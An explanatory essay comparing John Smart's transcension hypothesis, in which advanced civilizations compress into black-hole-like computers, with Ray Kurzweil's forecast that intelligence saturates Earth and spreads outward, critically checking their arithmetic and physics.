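# John Smart and Ray Kurzweil on Whether Advanced Intelligence Turns Inward or Spreads Through the Universe

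## The accelerating curve that both men start from

Ray Kurzweil and John Smart are American futurists who believe that technological change is speeding up and that machines will overtake human intelligence this century. They disagree about what happens next. Kurzweil expects intelligence to use up the matter and energy near Earth and then spread through the universe as fast as physics allows. Smart expects every advanced civilization to move into ever smaller and denser computation, ending in something like a black hole.

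Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. His early work on pattern recognition led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind, as The New Republic recounts in *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. He explained in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their inventions, so he began to model when it would be. Those models grew into a series of books, among them *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His dates have hardly changed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he has repeatedly named 2029 as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can, and he puts the singularity at 2045.

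Smart describes himself as a developmental systems theorist, meaning that he looks for predictable development, like an embryo's, in technology and the universe at large. According to Edge's *John Smart*, he started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999 and later chaired the nonprofit Institute for Accelerating Change. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) refers readers to Smart for a detailed history of ideas about acceleration. Kurzweil cofounded Singularity University, which sells courses to executives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Smart was advising the university on futures studies when Danaylov (2012) interviewed him for *John Smart*.

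### The singularity and the law behind it

The technological singularity is the period when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann said that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would then do the same. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its current meaning in 1983.

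In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, Kurzweil sided with the philosopher Max More's view of the singularity as a "surge", in which the pace of change stays finite at every date but becomes too fast for anyone without technological help to keep up. This differs from a singularity in mathematics, which is a point where a quantity goes to infinity.

Kurzweil attributes the surge to the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of evolution and technology supplies tools that speed up the next, so progress grows exponentially. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, for example, but later used computers to design new ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil extends the pattern back through biology, writing that primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the major body plans of the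 Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He also describes a second feedback, in which people invest more money in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises.

In the exchange with More he gave a short derivation. Let $V$ be computing power per unit cost and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

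$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V.$$

Substituting the first assumption into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, whose solution is an exponential. This result depends mostly on the second assumption. If discoveries get harder as they accumulate, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to only the square root of computing power, then $W$ grows as the square of time, which is still accelerating but no longer exponential.

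Kurzweil agrees that no single technology improves exponentially forever. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) describes each one as following an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method exhausts its potential. By then a successor is usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink a vacuum tube and keep the vacuum inside it, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

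A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose every technology improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls, and its successor picks up where it stopped. On a logarithmic scale, the technologies form a staircase with steps of equal height and depth. The staircase follows a straight line, which on that scale represents exponential growth. This only works if the steps stay the same size. If the second technology offers only a hundredfold gain and the third only tenfold, the staircase flattens and the whole sequence traces one large S.

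Computing has followed this stepwise pattern well. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote in 2001. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of those five technologies.

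### A century worth 20,000 years

Kurzweil's best-known figure concerns progress in general. He argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He repeated the figure in *Reinventing Humanity*, an essay for the March–April 2006 issue of *The Futurist*, in a feature that Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*.

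The sum is easy to check. Set the rate in 2000 at one "year of progress" per calendar year. After $t$ years the rate is $2^{t/10}$, and the century's total is

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{10}-1\right) \approx 14{,}800.$$

That is the order of magnitude Kurzweil states. He also holds that the acceleration is itself increasing. A slightly shorter doubling time of nine and a half years gives about 20,000 years, which matches his figure. For the twentieth century, the same formula gives about 14 years of progress at the rate of 2000, while Kurzweil says about 20. His ratio of roughly a thousand between the two centuries equals ten doublings, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

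Kurzweil wrote in the essay that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the following 20 only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Michael Bess continued the halving for fifteen rounds and reached, after about 27 years, a doubling that takes roughly eight hours, which he called absurd. Endless halving would indeed pack infinite change into 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as in Kurzweil's model, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and total progress stays finite at every date. Bess's objection is therefore fair as a criticism of Kurzweil's wording but weaker as a criticism of his model.

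The arithmetic assumes the doubling, so it cannot be evidence for it. Kurzweil supports the doubling with the intervals between major events and the speed at which people adopt new inventions, which are both much harder to measure than the speed of a computer.

### What Smart took from Kurzweil, and what he did not

Smart wrote one of the four commentaries that *The Futurist* printed with Kurzweil's essay. He called Kurzweil's explanation of technological acceleration curves a major contribution, and he agreed that many trends in computing are predictable even when nobody knows which device will continue them. He had been teaching this view for some years. *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003), a set of notes on a talk Smart gave at Stanford, describes a slide with a formula that the chemist Richard Dickerson devised in 1977 to predict how many protein structures scientists would have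 solved by a given date. The formula gave 12,066 for March 2001, and the actual count was 12,123.

The Stanford talk also included a timeline of shortening ages, in which the industrial age lasts 180 years, the information age 70, a "symbiotic age" 30 and an "autonomy age" 10, with the singularity at about 2060. Smart urged his audience to buy Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He drew on Kurzweil for the price-performance curves, the timing of events in evolution and history, and some of his confidence in prediction.

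Smart also drew on thinkers other than Kurzweil. He credits the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a law of acceleration from the doubling of coal output and later applied it to thought itself. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of such forecasts, notes that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. From the astronomer Carl Sagan, Smart took the cosmic calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year and puts all of science in the last seconds of December 31. From the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, he took a measure of energy flow per gram, which rises from about 2 units for a star to 150,000 for a human brain and far higher for a computer chip. He also credits the designer Buckminster Fuller, who argued that technology keeps doing more with less, and Béla Nagy and colleagues, who studied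 long-run growth in information technology. Smart was not simply Kurzweil's follower, since he was running his own website on acceleration the year *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out.

Kurzweil's chart shows calculations per second per thousand dollars. Smart, who praises the curves, read them in his commentary as a record of technologies that use less energy, space and time for what they deliver. Both readings fit the history of computers, since cheaper chips were mostly smaller chips, but only Smart's makes shrinkage central.

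Smart's stated disagreement with Kurzweil in 2006 was about biology. Kurzweil expected genetics and nanotechnology to rebuild the human body within decades. Smart thought living tissue was too frail, slow and complex for that, and too well protected from change by its own molecular machinery and by social custom. By the time anyone could improve it substantially, he argued, machines would offer something more interesting and few people would want to. Kurzweil himself cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that biology, however finely tuned, will never match what engineers can eventually build, so the two men differed mainly over how much biology would be re-engineered in the meantime. Kurzweil's printed reply addressed only another commentator, Richard Eckersley, who had asked why anyone would want such a future. Kurzweil's essay also contained a paragraph on intelligence expanding outward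 into the universe, which Smart didn't discuss in his commentary.

### Chosen events and leveling curves

The most persistent critic of the shared curve is Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who collected data that Kurzweil uses in his central chart of accelerating events. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis described gathering 302 events from various scientists' timelines and grouping them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He acknowledged that he had to supply the dates missing from one timeline, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was a biology professor's class assignment.

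Modis also suggested that the acceleration may be an illusion of memory, since people recall more events from the last century than from any one century of antiquity. Suppose a historian lists about as many events from the last ten years as from ten to a hundred years ago, and as many again from a hundred to a thousand years ago. The list will crowd toward the present just as Kurzweil's does, whether the historian is writing now or in 1500. Modis has since played down this worry. He argues that the greatest events stay in memory and that the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance on, largely determine his fits, but six hand-picked points are weak evidence for a law of the universe.

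An exponential curve fitted to the milestones implied five new ones between 2009 and 2021, while an S-curve implied one in 2033 and another in 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) judged that none of the five had occurred and favored the S-curve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. He now thinks change is peaking at about the present and expects the next milestone around 2050. By his count, the exponential forecast failed badly and the S-curve forecast was ten years too late. But what counts as a milestone is still a matter of choice, and 25 of the 128 events in his new list came from ChatGPT, subject to his editing.

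Modis's other objection concerns the shape of growth. The standard S-curve is the logistic function,

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1+e^{-\alpha(t-t_0)}},$$

where $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $\alpha$ the steepness. In its early stretch it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15 percent only when growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential may have only about a sevenfold increase left in it. Cumulative US oil production fitted an exponential from 1859 to 1951 and then bent away.

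Kurzweil replies that new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2005), he told an audience that year that molecular computing and nanotubes would succeed transistors as transistors had succeeded vacuum tubes. Modis answers that any such sequence follows a larger S-curve, which eventually levels off too. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the leveling will take. He does expect a limit, set by how much computation matter and energy can support, and his forecast for the universe begins when intelligence on Earth reaches it.

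How long the leveling takes is an empirical question, and S-curves have predicted it poorly. In 2005 Modis fitted one to US internet use and found a ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but the figure is now about 92 percent. Economics provides better evidence against Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini cite work suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means that steady progress requires ever more researchers. This contradicts the second assumption in Kurzweil's derivation. He expects machines to make up the shortfall: a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, would do a millennium's work in a year. If he is right, the curve can continue, but its continuation depends on the singularity it is supposed to predict.

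Smart has a different answer to the problem of growth leveling off. He told his Stanford audience that populations stop growing because they exhaust the resources of their niche or meet competitors of similar complexity. He thought computation escapes both limits because each new generation needs less space, time, energy and matter to do the same work. Total consumption can still rise while each operation uses less, so this is less certain than he made it sound. But if he is right, a civilization that has filled its surroundings can keep growing without taking more territory.

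## Smart's forecast: ever denser computation, ending near a black hole

Smart presented this idea as the transcension hypothesis at a Royal Society conference in 2010. It holds that all sufficiently advanced civilizations disappear from view because they move into inner space, his name for very small scales of space, time, energy and matter. His 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, starts from an analogy between the universe and an embryo.

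### The universe as an organism

In 2008 Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded a research community around the idea of an "evo devo universe", named after evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how embryos' growth evolves. In this model most processes in the universe are evolutionary, meaning experimental and unpredictable, while a few are developmental, meaning they reach much the same result every time. The developmental processes set the limits within which everything else varies. Identical twins have different fingerprints but go through the same stages at about the same ages, and Smart thinks two stars of the same type also differ in detail but develop alike. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart 2021) and the discussion beneath it put the split at roughly 95 percent unpredictable change to 5 percent predictable.

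If the universe develops civilizations as a body develops organs, their late stages should be alike everywhere. The hypothesis's claim about all advanced civilizations depends on this premise.

But an embryo develops predictably because its ancestors reproduced countless times and it inherited the genes that worked. A universe that developed in the same sense would also need ancestors, heredity and selection. Smart finds these in the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, in which each black hole produces a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that make the most black holes therefore leave the most descendants. Smart adds that intelligence may take part in this reproduction.

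Nobody has observed a universe reproducing. Dead stars have probably left some hundred million black holes in our galaxy alone, so even if Smolin is right, selection would do little to favor intelligence unless civilizations were extremely common or produced better offspring than stars do. Regularity alone does not imply heredity. Similar stars age in similar ways because the same physics acts on the same ingredients. Smart wants scientists to test a "developmental hypothesis" alongside the usual assumption of randomness, but he had to ask a critic whether any suitable statistical method existed.

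### From galaxies to chips

Smart infers the direction of development from the fact that the most complex systems have appeared in ever smaller regions of space. The first were galaxies, followed by stars and planets within galaxies, living cells on a planet's surface, and human cities on a small part of that surface. He expects the next to be computer chips, which fill a small part of the cities. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal places Moore's law in the same long trend, which he says started with the birth of galaxies.

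One reader of the 2021 essay called this reasoning almost circular, because it is based on the dense places and leaves out everything that moved outward. People built Hong Kong, but they also settled nearly every habitable part of the planet, and small towns in Greece and Italy overtook older, denser civilizations in the great river valleys.

Smart's measure of complexity, energy flow per gram, which he borrowed from Chaisson, adds to the problem because it divides by mass and so favors small, hot objects. A chip scores higher than a brain, but few biologists would call it more complex for that reason. Cells were also a step toward smaller scales, and they then spread across the Earth. The historical record therefore fits a future with dense centers and a wide frontier at least as well as it fits the future Smart predicts.

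### Less space, time, energy and matter

Smart calls the trend behind the narrowing STEM compression. He claims that the most complex systems use less space, time, energy and matter per computation and pack computation more densely. Computers show all four reductions. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, filled a large room, weighed about 27 tonnes, drew 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second. A phone chip weighing about a gram does on the order of a trillion operations a second on five watts.

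This description contains two trends, which Smart tends to treat as one. Energy efficiency concerns the energy used per operation, which fell from 30 joules in ENIAC to about five trillionths of a joule in the phone. Energy density concerns the power flowing through each gram, which rose about a thousandfold. They are related by

$$\frac{\text{power}}{\text{mass}} = \frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{mass}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{operation}}.$$

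Energy density rose only because speed per gram increased even faster than energy per operation fell. If engineers had focused more on efficiency and less on speed, chips would have become cooler and less energy-dense. Efficiency and density can also conflict, because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum heat proportional to temperature. Efficient computers should therefore run cold, while packing more power into less matter tends to make it hot.

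Vidal supports the move to small scales with a ranking by the cosmologist John Barrow. The Barrow scale grades civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size through genes, molecules and atoms down to the structure of space and time. Centauri Dreams reports that Vidal argues there is more to explore at scales smaller than ours than at larger ones. There are about 35 factors of ten from one meter down to the Planck length, the scale at which known physics stops working, and only about 27 from one meter up to the size of the observable universe. That count is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone could build at those small scales, and for most of the range below the atom there is no known material for a machine.

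### Computronium and the last step

A civilization that follows the trend will eventually turn its planets into computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. After that, it can grow by gathering more matter or by packing what it has more tightly. Smart expects it to pack matter more tightly, because the speed of light makes distant matter less useful as a mind gets faster.

Suppose a mind completes one cycle of thought every femtosecond, or $10^{-15}$ seconds. The nearest star is 4.24 light-years away, so a one-way signal takes about $1.3\times10^{8}$ seconds, or about $10^{23}$ cycles. If a person completes one cycle every hundredth of a second, that many cycles would take a person 3,000 times the age of the universe. Smart estimates a much smaller gap, with electronic thinking seven million times faster than biological thinking. Even at that ratio, a message to the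 nearest star would seem to an electronic mind to take 30 million years.

This gives a fast mind a good reason to keep its working parts close together, but a weaker reason to leave distant matter alone, since a civilization could send out machines and keep thinking while they travel.

Smart calls the final event the developmental singularity, in which a civilization rapidly reorganizes its planets' matter into computers near black-hole density. The radius at which a mass $M$ becomes a black hole is

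$$r_s = \frac{2GM}{c^2},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. For the Earth this gives about 9 millimeters and for Jupiter about 2.8 meters.

The formula is established physics, but no known process could carry out the compression. An Earth squeezed to a radius of 9 millimeters would be about ten trillion times denser than an atomic nucleus. The required density falls with the square of the mass, reaching that of a nucleus only at about nine times the mass of the Sun. A civilization could therefore make a black hole more easily if it first collected several stars.

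### A timetable of 250 to 600 years

Smart expects computing to reach its limits within about 250 to 600 years. The lower figure comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd found a gap of forty orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the best that one kilogram of matter could do. Closing that gap would take about 133 doublings, or roughly 250 years at one doubling every two years. Lloyd included this calculation to show the size of the gap and called the extrapolation "highly unlikely".

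The upper figure comes from *Universal Limits on Computation*, in which the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated that no civilization could ever process more than about $10^{120}$ bits. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months would double 400 times in 600 years, growing by a factor of about $10^{120}$. Smart has cited the 600 years as the time left before engineers reach the Planck scale, but Krauss and Starkman derived the limit for a civilization that harvests energy across the reachable universe at nearly the speed of light. A civilization that stays at home would reach its own limit sooner.

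We can estimate how much sooner from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, which put the total for all the world's computers in 2001 at no more than about $10^{23}$ operations a second. An ideal computer with the mass of the Earth could reach about $3\times10^{75}$. Getting there would take 174 doublings, or 260 to 350 years if each doubling takes eighteen months to two years. Smart's range is therefore arithmetically reasonable, provided that exponential growth continues without a break for centuries.

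### What Smart expects a black hole to offer

Smart's reasons why an advanced civilization would want to live near a black hole range from established physics to pure speculation. The best-supported reason is faster internal communication, because signals take less time to cross a smaller object.

Time dilation is also well established. A clock at rest at distance $r$ from the center of a black hole runs slow by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r_s/r}$, so an observer beside it would see the outside universe speed up. Smart values this as one-way travel into the future. But for a million years to pass outside during each year on the clock, $r$ must exceed $r_s$ by only one part in a trillion. At an Earth-mass black hole, anything hovering there would have to withstand gravity about $5\times10^{23}$ times as strong as at the Earth's surface. The civilization would also do a million times less thinking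 per outside year, which is odd if it left the stars alone because they were too slow.

Going inside the black hole would be worse for a mind that runs one cycle per femtosecond. According to general relativity, anything that crosses the horizon of an Earth-mass black hole reaches the center within about 46 picoseconds, so the mind would have time for at most about 46,000 cycles.

Smart also thinks a black hole would make an excellent telescope, because its gravity focuses light onto observers orbiting it. This effect, called gravitational lensing, is real, but a commenter pointed out that it only helps observers outside the hole.

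Smart's boldest hope is that all advanced civilizations will meet. He suggests that the universe keeps them apart while they develop so that each learns something different, and that they share what they have learned when they reach this final state. He lists wormholes, hyperspace and entanglement as possible mechanisms, each with a question mark. No one has seen a wormhole, and in standard quantum theory entanglement cannot carry a message. Black holes do merge when galaxies collide, but nothing in known physics would let their occupants communicate afterward. Smart thinks the merged civilizations might then help create a new universe, an idea that depends on Smolin's theory and on some way of passing information from the old universe to the new one. He acknowledges that much of this is speculation, and he has said that the end state will be "some kind of gateway" rather than an ordinary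 black hole.

### Does compression produce more computation?

Lloyd's work is the best test of the claim that denser is better. He showed that the number of operations a computer can perform each second depends only on its energy $E$:

$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Volume does not appear. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass turned to energy through $E=mc^2$, can perform at most $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations a second, whether it fills a liter or has collapsed into a black hole. Squeezing a computer that already runs at this limit adds no operations at all.

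Compression does change memory, and whether it helps depends on the mass. Compressing one kilogram from a liter to a black hole cuts its memory from about $10^{31}$ bits to $4\times10^{16}$, which counts against Smart's forecast at that mass. The result reverses at larger masses because a black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass. For matter at the density of water, the crossover comes at about $6\times10^{14}$ kilograms, the mass of a large comet. At the scale Smart has in mind, that of the Earth, Lloyd's formulas give about $10^{56}$ bits if the planet's energy fills its present volume and $10^{66}$ bits if it is a black hole, a ten-billionfold increase.

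It also cuts delay. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth and less than a tenth of a nanosecond to go halfway around the horizon of an Earth-mass black hole. The shorter delay helps with serial problems, in which each step needs the result of the one before, but does little for problems that split into many independent parts. Because the same number of operations is now shared among far more bits, each bit flips only about 2.4 billion times a second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

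The square law also counts against Smart's forecast. Doubling a black hole's mass doubles its speed and quadruples its memory, so a civilization that values total computation has a strong reason to expand and gather more matter, even though compression reduces delay.

Physicists don't know whether a black hole can compute at all. Lloyd proposes encoding a problem in the matter that forms the hole and reading the answer from the faint radiation it emits as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation preserves the information, and Lloyd says a firm answer must wait for a theory of quantum gravity. A one-kilogram hole would evaporate, and so finish computing, in about $10^{-19}$ seconds. An Earth-mass hole would take more than $10^{47}$ years, and it could not begin to shrink until the universe had cooled below the hole's temperature of 0.02 degrees above absolute zero.

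Much of the possible improvement does not require such extremes. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. Gaining the remaining factor of $10^{11}$ requires turning the matter into energy at around a billion degrees. Removing errors from this hotter machine would alone take $4\times10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

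### Better chips and bigger power bills

Computing in 2026 does not appear to be escaping resource limits as Smart describes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. But power use kept rising. By September 2026 the largest AI data center had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a projection by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues that, if exponential growth continues, computing will need more power than the whole biosphere in roughly a century.

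These figures contradict the claim about resource limits, but they do not yet refute the transcension hypothesis, because STEM compression concerns only the resources used per computation. Total use rises because people compute much more as computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to use up nearby resources before it leaves, so rising power use on Earth fits both forecasts. The forecasts diverge only when local resources run short.

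### Whether denser minds become kinder

In the 2021 essay, Smart also argues that ethics and empathy grow with the complexity of a network, so machine intelligence will be more ethical, stable and self-restrained than biological life could be. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Rutger Bregman on the long decline of violence, but acknowledges that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

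He also thinks development protects complex systems, much as an immune system protects a body. Mass extinctions destroyed most species, he says, but left the core set of developmental genes almost intact, and new forms then appeared faster than before. He reads the fall of Rome the same way. The empire failed, but monks spread useful techniques, water wheels multiplied across Europe, and scientific learning moved to the Middle East.

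Smart noted that development fails less often in adults than in embryos. A commenter named Alex replied that Smart had mistaken survivorship bias for growing stability, since embryos with serious defects die early and leave the healthy ones behind. Smart responded that he meant a real change in the odds of survival, caused mainly by maturing regulation inside the organism.

A falling death rate does not by itself show that individuals become safer over time, because the rate also falls when the most vulnerable die first. Suppose half of a group faces a 50 percent risk of death in each period and the other half faces 1 percent. The average risk among those still alive starts at about 25 percent and falls to about 1 percent after ten periods, although no individual has become safer. Biologists can separate the two effects by studying many embryos, but nobody can do the same for civilizations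 because we know of only our own.

Alex also argued that complex networks can be brittle. Losing one top predator can degrade a whole ecosystem, and the supply-chain failures of 2021 spread from one industry to the next. Smart agreed that old systems become rigid and fail, but held that knowledge survives because networks store it in many places and their centers move after a catastrophe. This defense fits badly with the rest of his forecast, because a civilization packed into a sphere 9 millimeters across has nowhere else to keep a copy.

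Other readers objected to the word "good". One said that people treat pigs terribly while thinking well of themselves, and that aliens might be just as moral toward their own kind and treat humans the way we treat pigs. In reply to another reader, Smart cited the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's self-domestication hypothesis, which is that early human groups killed or expelled their most violent members and so bred a gentler species. A commenter named Mike answered that societies often kill their reformers instead, citing Martin Luther King and Alexei Navalny. Killing reformers would select for obedience, which is easy to mistake for ethics.

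Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". Smart does not expect people to control it either, and he describes the move to postbiological life as a train that nobody could stop. Unlike Kurzweil, he trusts the machines' own development to make them safe. His evidence for that comes mainly from the history of one species, humans, who have not yet lived alongside anything smarter than themselves.

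## Kurzweil's forecast: fill the neighbourhood, then spread outward

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides history since the big bang into six epochs, ending with the spread of intelligence through the universe. In each epoch, information takes a new form, which evolution uses to create the next one.

### From atoms to merged minds

In the epoch of physics and chemistry, information existed only in the structure of atoms and molecules. The epoch of biology began when organisms started to store genetic information in DNA. The epoch of brains followed, in which animals could store and process information from their senses, and then the epoch of technology. Kurzweil says the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computers were doubling in capacity roughly every year.

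The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, the merger of human and machine intelligence. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform about $10^{26}$ calculations a second, and that genetic engineering could hardly raise that figure. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expects people to exceed this limit from about 2030 with nanobots, microscopic robots that would travel through the bloodstream and link neurons to computers. He expects machine intelligence to far exceed biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. He still calls the resulting intelligence human because it comes from human civilization.

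In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil raises a puzzle about this that he never quite solves. Suppose doctors scan a man's brain, build a working copy and then destroy the original. The copy claims to be the man, but the man seems to be dead. Now suppose they instead replace his brain with artificial parts a little at a time. He and his friends would agree at every stage that he had survived, yet the result is again an artificial brain and no original. The puzzle matters to the cosmic forecast because only copies of minds would travel between the stars, so the "we" that Kurzweil says will fill the universe may be our heirs rather than us.

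In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, the universe "wakes up". Intelligence reorganizes the matter and energy around it for computation, spreads outward from Earth, and eventually decides how the universe will end. Kurzweil believes that a universe full of intelligence would be conscious, and about as close to God as he can imagine. He also argues that no objective test can establish whether anything is conscious, so by his own standard nobody could confirm that the universe had woken up. His claim about matter and computation is at least a physical one, and he repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where the six epochs again end with intelligence turning ordinary matter across the universe into computronium.

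### Inward first

Kurzweil expects miniaturization as much as Smart does. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) asked of intelligence, "Does it grow in or does it grow out?" and answered that it does both. Growing inward means computing with finer structures, and growing outward means using more matter. In 2005 he reported that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every two years while the number of chips grew by 8.3 percent a year. Over a decade, those rates multiply the transistors on a chip by 32 and the number of chips by only 2.2, so the computer industry he described was growing mostly inward, much as Smart would predict.

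Kurzweil also said in 2002 that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold per decade in each dimension. Chip features then measured about 100 nanometers. At that rate they would reach the size of a proton in about 110 years and the Planck length in about 370, which falls within Smart's range of 250 to 600 years. The two men agree on the trend but disagree about how far engineers can continue it. Kurzweil thought engineers might get below the scale of the atom, but that manipulating strings and quarks would be "a barrier" and would push growth outward. By 2005 he was more cautious and called subatomic computing speculation. Kurzweil (2005), in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, describes inward growth as approaching an asymptote, after which computation spreads across the Earth, then the solar system and beyond.

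The forecasts therefore agree up to local saturation, when all the matter and energy within easy reach is computing as well as physics allows. Kurzweil expects this early in the twenty-second century, well before Smart does. His date depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. He projects that a thousand dollars, which bought $10^8$ calculations a second in 2000, will buy $10^{60}$ in 2100. That takes 173 doublings, or one every seven months on average.

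So far the pace has not increased. A graphics card that Nvidia priced at $999 in 2025 performs about $6\times10^{13}$ standard calculations a second, which implies one doubling every 16 months since 2000. Counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses shortens the doubling time to 12 or 13 months, still no faster than the rate Kurzweil reported in 2001. At one doubling a year, we would reach his figure for 2100 around 2173.

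### A full solar system

Kurzweil multiplies the solar system's mass, $2\times10^{30}$ kilograms, by Lloyd's maximum of about $10^{50}$ calculations a second per kilogram to get an upper limit of about $10^{80}$ calculations a second. He also estimates that using only a twentieth of one percent of the matter would give $10^{69}$ calculations a second with cool, solid computers and $10^{77}$ with the hot kind that Lloyd's maximum requires. Even this small fraction is $10^{27}$ kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter, because the total includes the Sun, which contains almost all of the solar system's mass.

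More detailed designs would perform much less computation. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg analyzed a design for a diamond-like computer called Zeus, with nearly twice the mass of the Earth, and estimated its peak at $10^{61}$ calculations a second. Zeus could erase only $2.6\times10^{32}$ bits a second without overheating, so to reach that peak it would have to run almost perfectly reversibly, erasing only one bit for every $4\times10^{28}$ calculations.

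Kurzweil prefers the computer scientist Robert Bradbury's idea of a "Matrioshka brain", in which shells of computers surround the Sun and each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. It would be spread out to collect sunlight and shed heat, while Smart's structure would be as small as possible to cut delay. A civilization that had built a Matrioshka brain would already have plenty of practice at working over long distances.

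### Leaving home

Kurzweil's account of how intelligence spreads from a full solar system to the stars has hardly changed. In 2001 he wrote that an intelligence that has saturated its surroundings can keep evolving only by expanding. In 2005 he wrote that we will have "no choice" but to expand, and in 2006 that the expansion will quickly reach the fastest speed possible.

The travelers would be swarms of self-replicating nanobots. A few would find carbon and other materials in a new planetary system and build copies of themselves, then receive software from home by radio or laser. Kurzweil argues that machines this small could travel at close to the speed of light, and he dismisses worries about collisions with interstellar matter as left over from when people imagined sending crews.

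Even very small probes would face this problem. A cube of carbon one micron across, moving at 99 percent of the speed of light, carries about 1,900 joules, as much as a rifle bullet. On the way to the nearest star, thin interstellar hydrogen would give it roughly a hundred million grays of radiation, thousands of times what hardened electronics usually survive. Kurzweil suggests that an established colony could catch later arrivals, but he does not say how the first ones would stop. Probes at a tenth of light speed would carry about a thousandth of the energy, so expansion looks more feasible if it is slower than he expects.

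### A bet against the speed of light

Kurzweil accepts that filling the universe at light speed would take billions of years. In 2002 he calculated that it would take only 300 years if intelligence could get around that limit. Computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold per decade, so 300 years of growth would multiply it by $10^{90}$, and Lloyd had estimated that the universe can hold about $10^{90}$ bits.

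One way around the limit would be to change the speed of light. Two physicists at Los Alamos studied the remains of a natural nuclear reactor in West Africa and inferred that a constant related to the speed of light had shifted by 4.5 parts in a hundred million over two billion years. If the whole shift came from the speed of light, that speed rose by about 13 meters per second. Kurzweil hoped that engineers could amplify the effect, as aircraft designers amplified the slight drop in air pressure over a curved wing. More precise comparisons of atomic clocks have since found no such drift.

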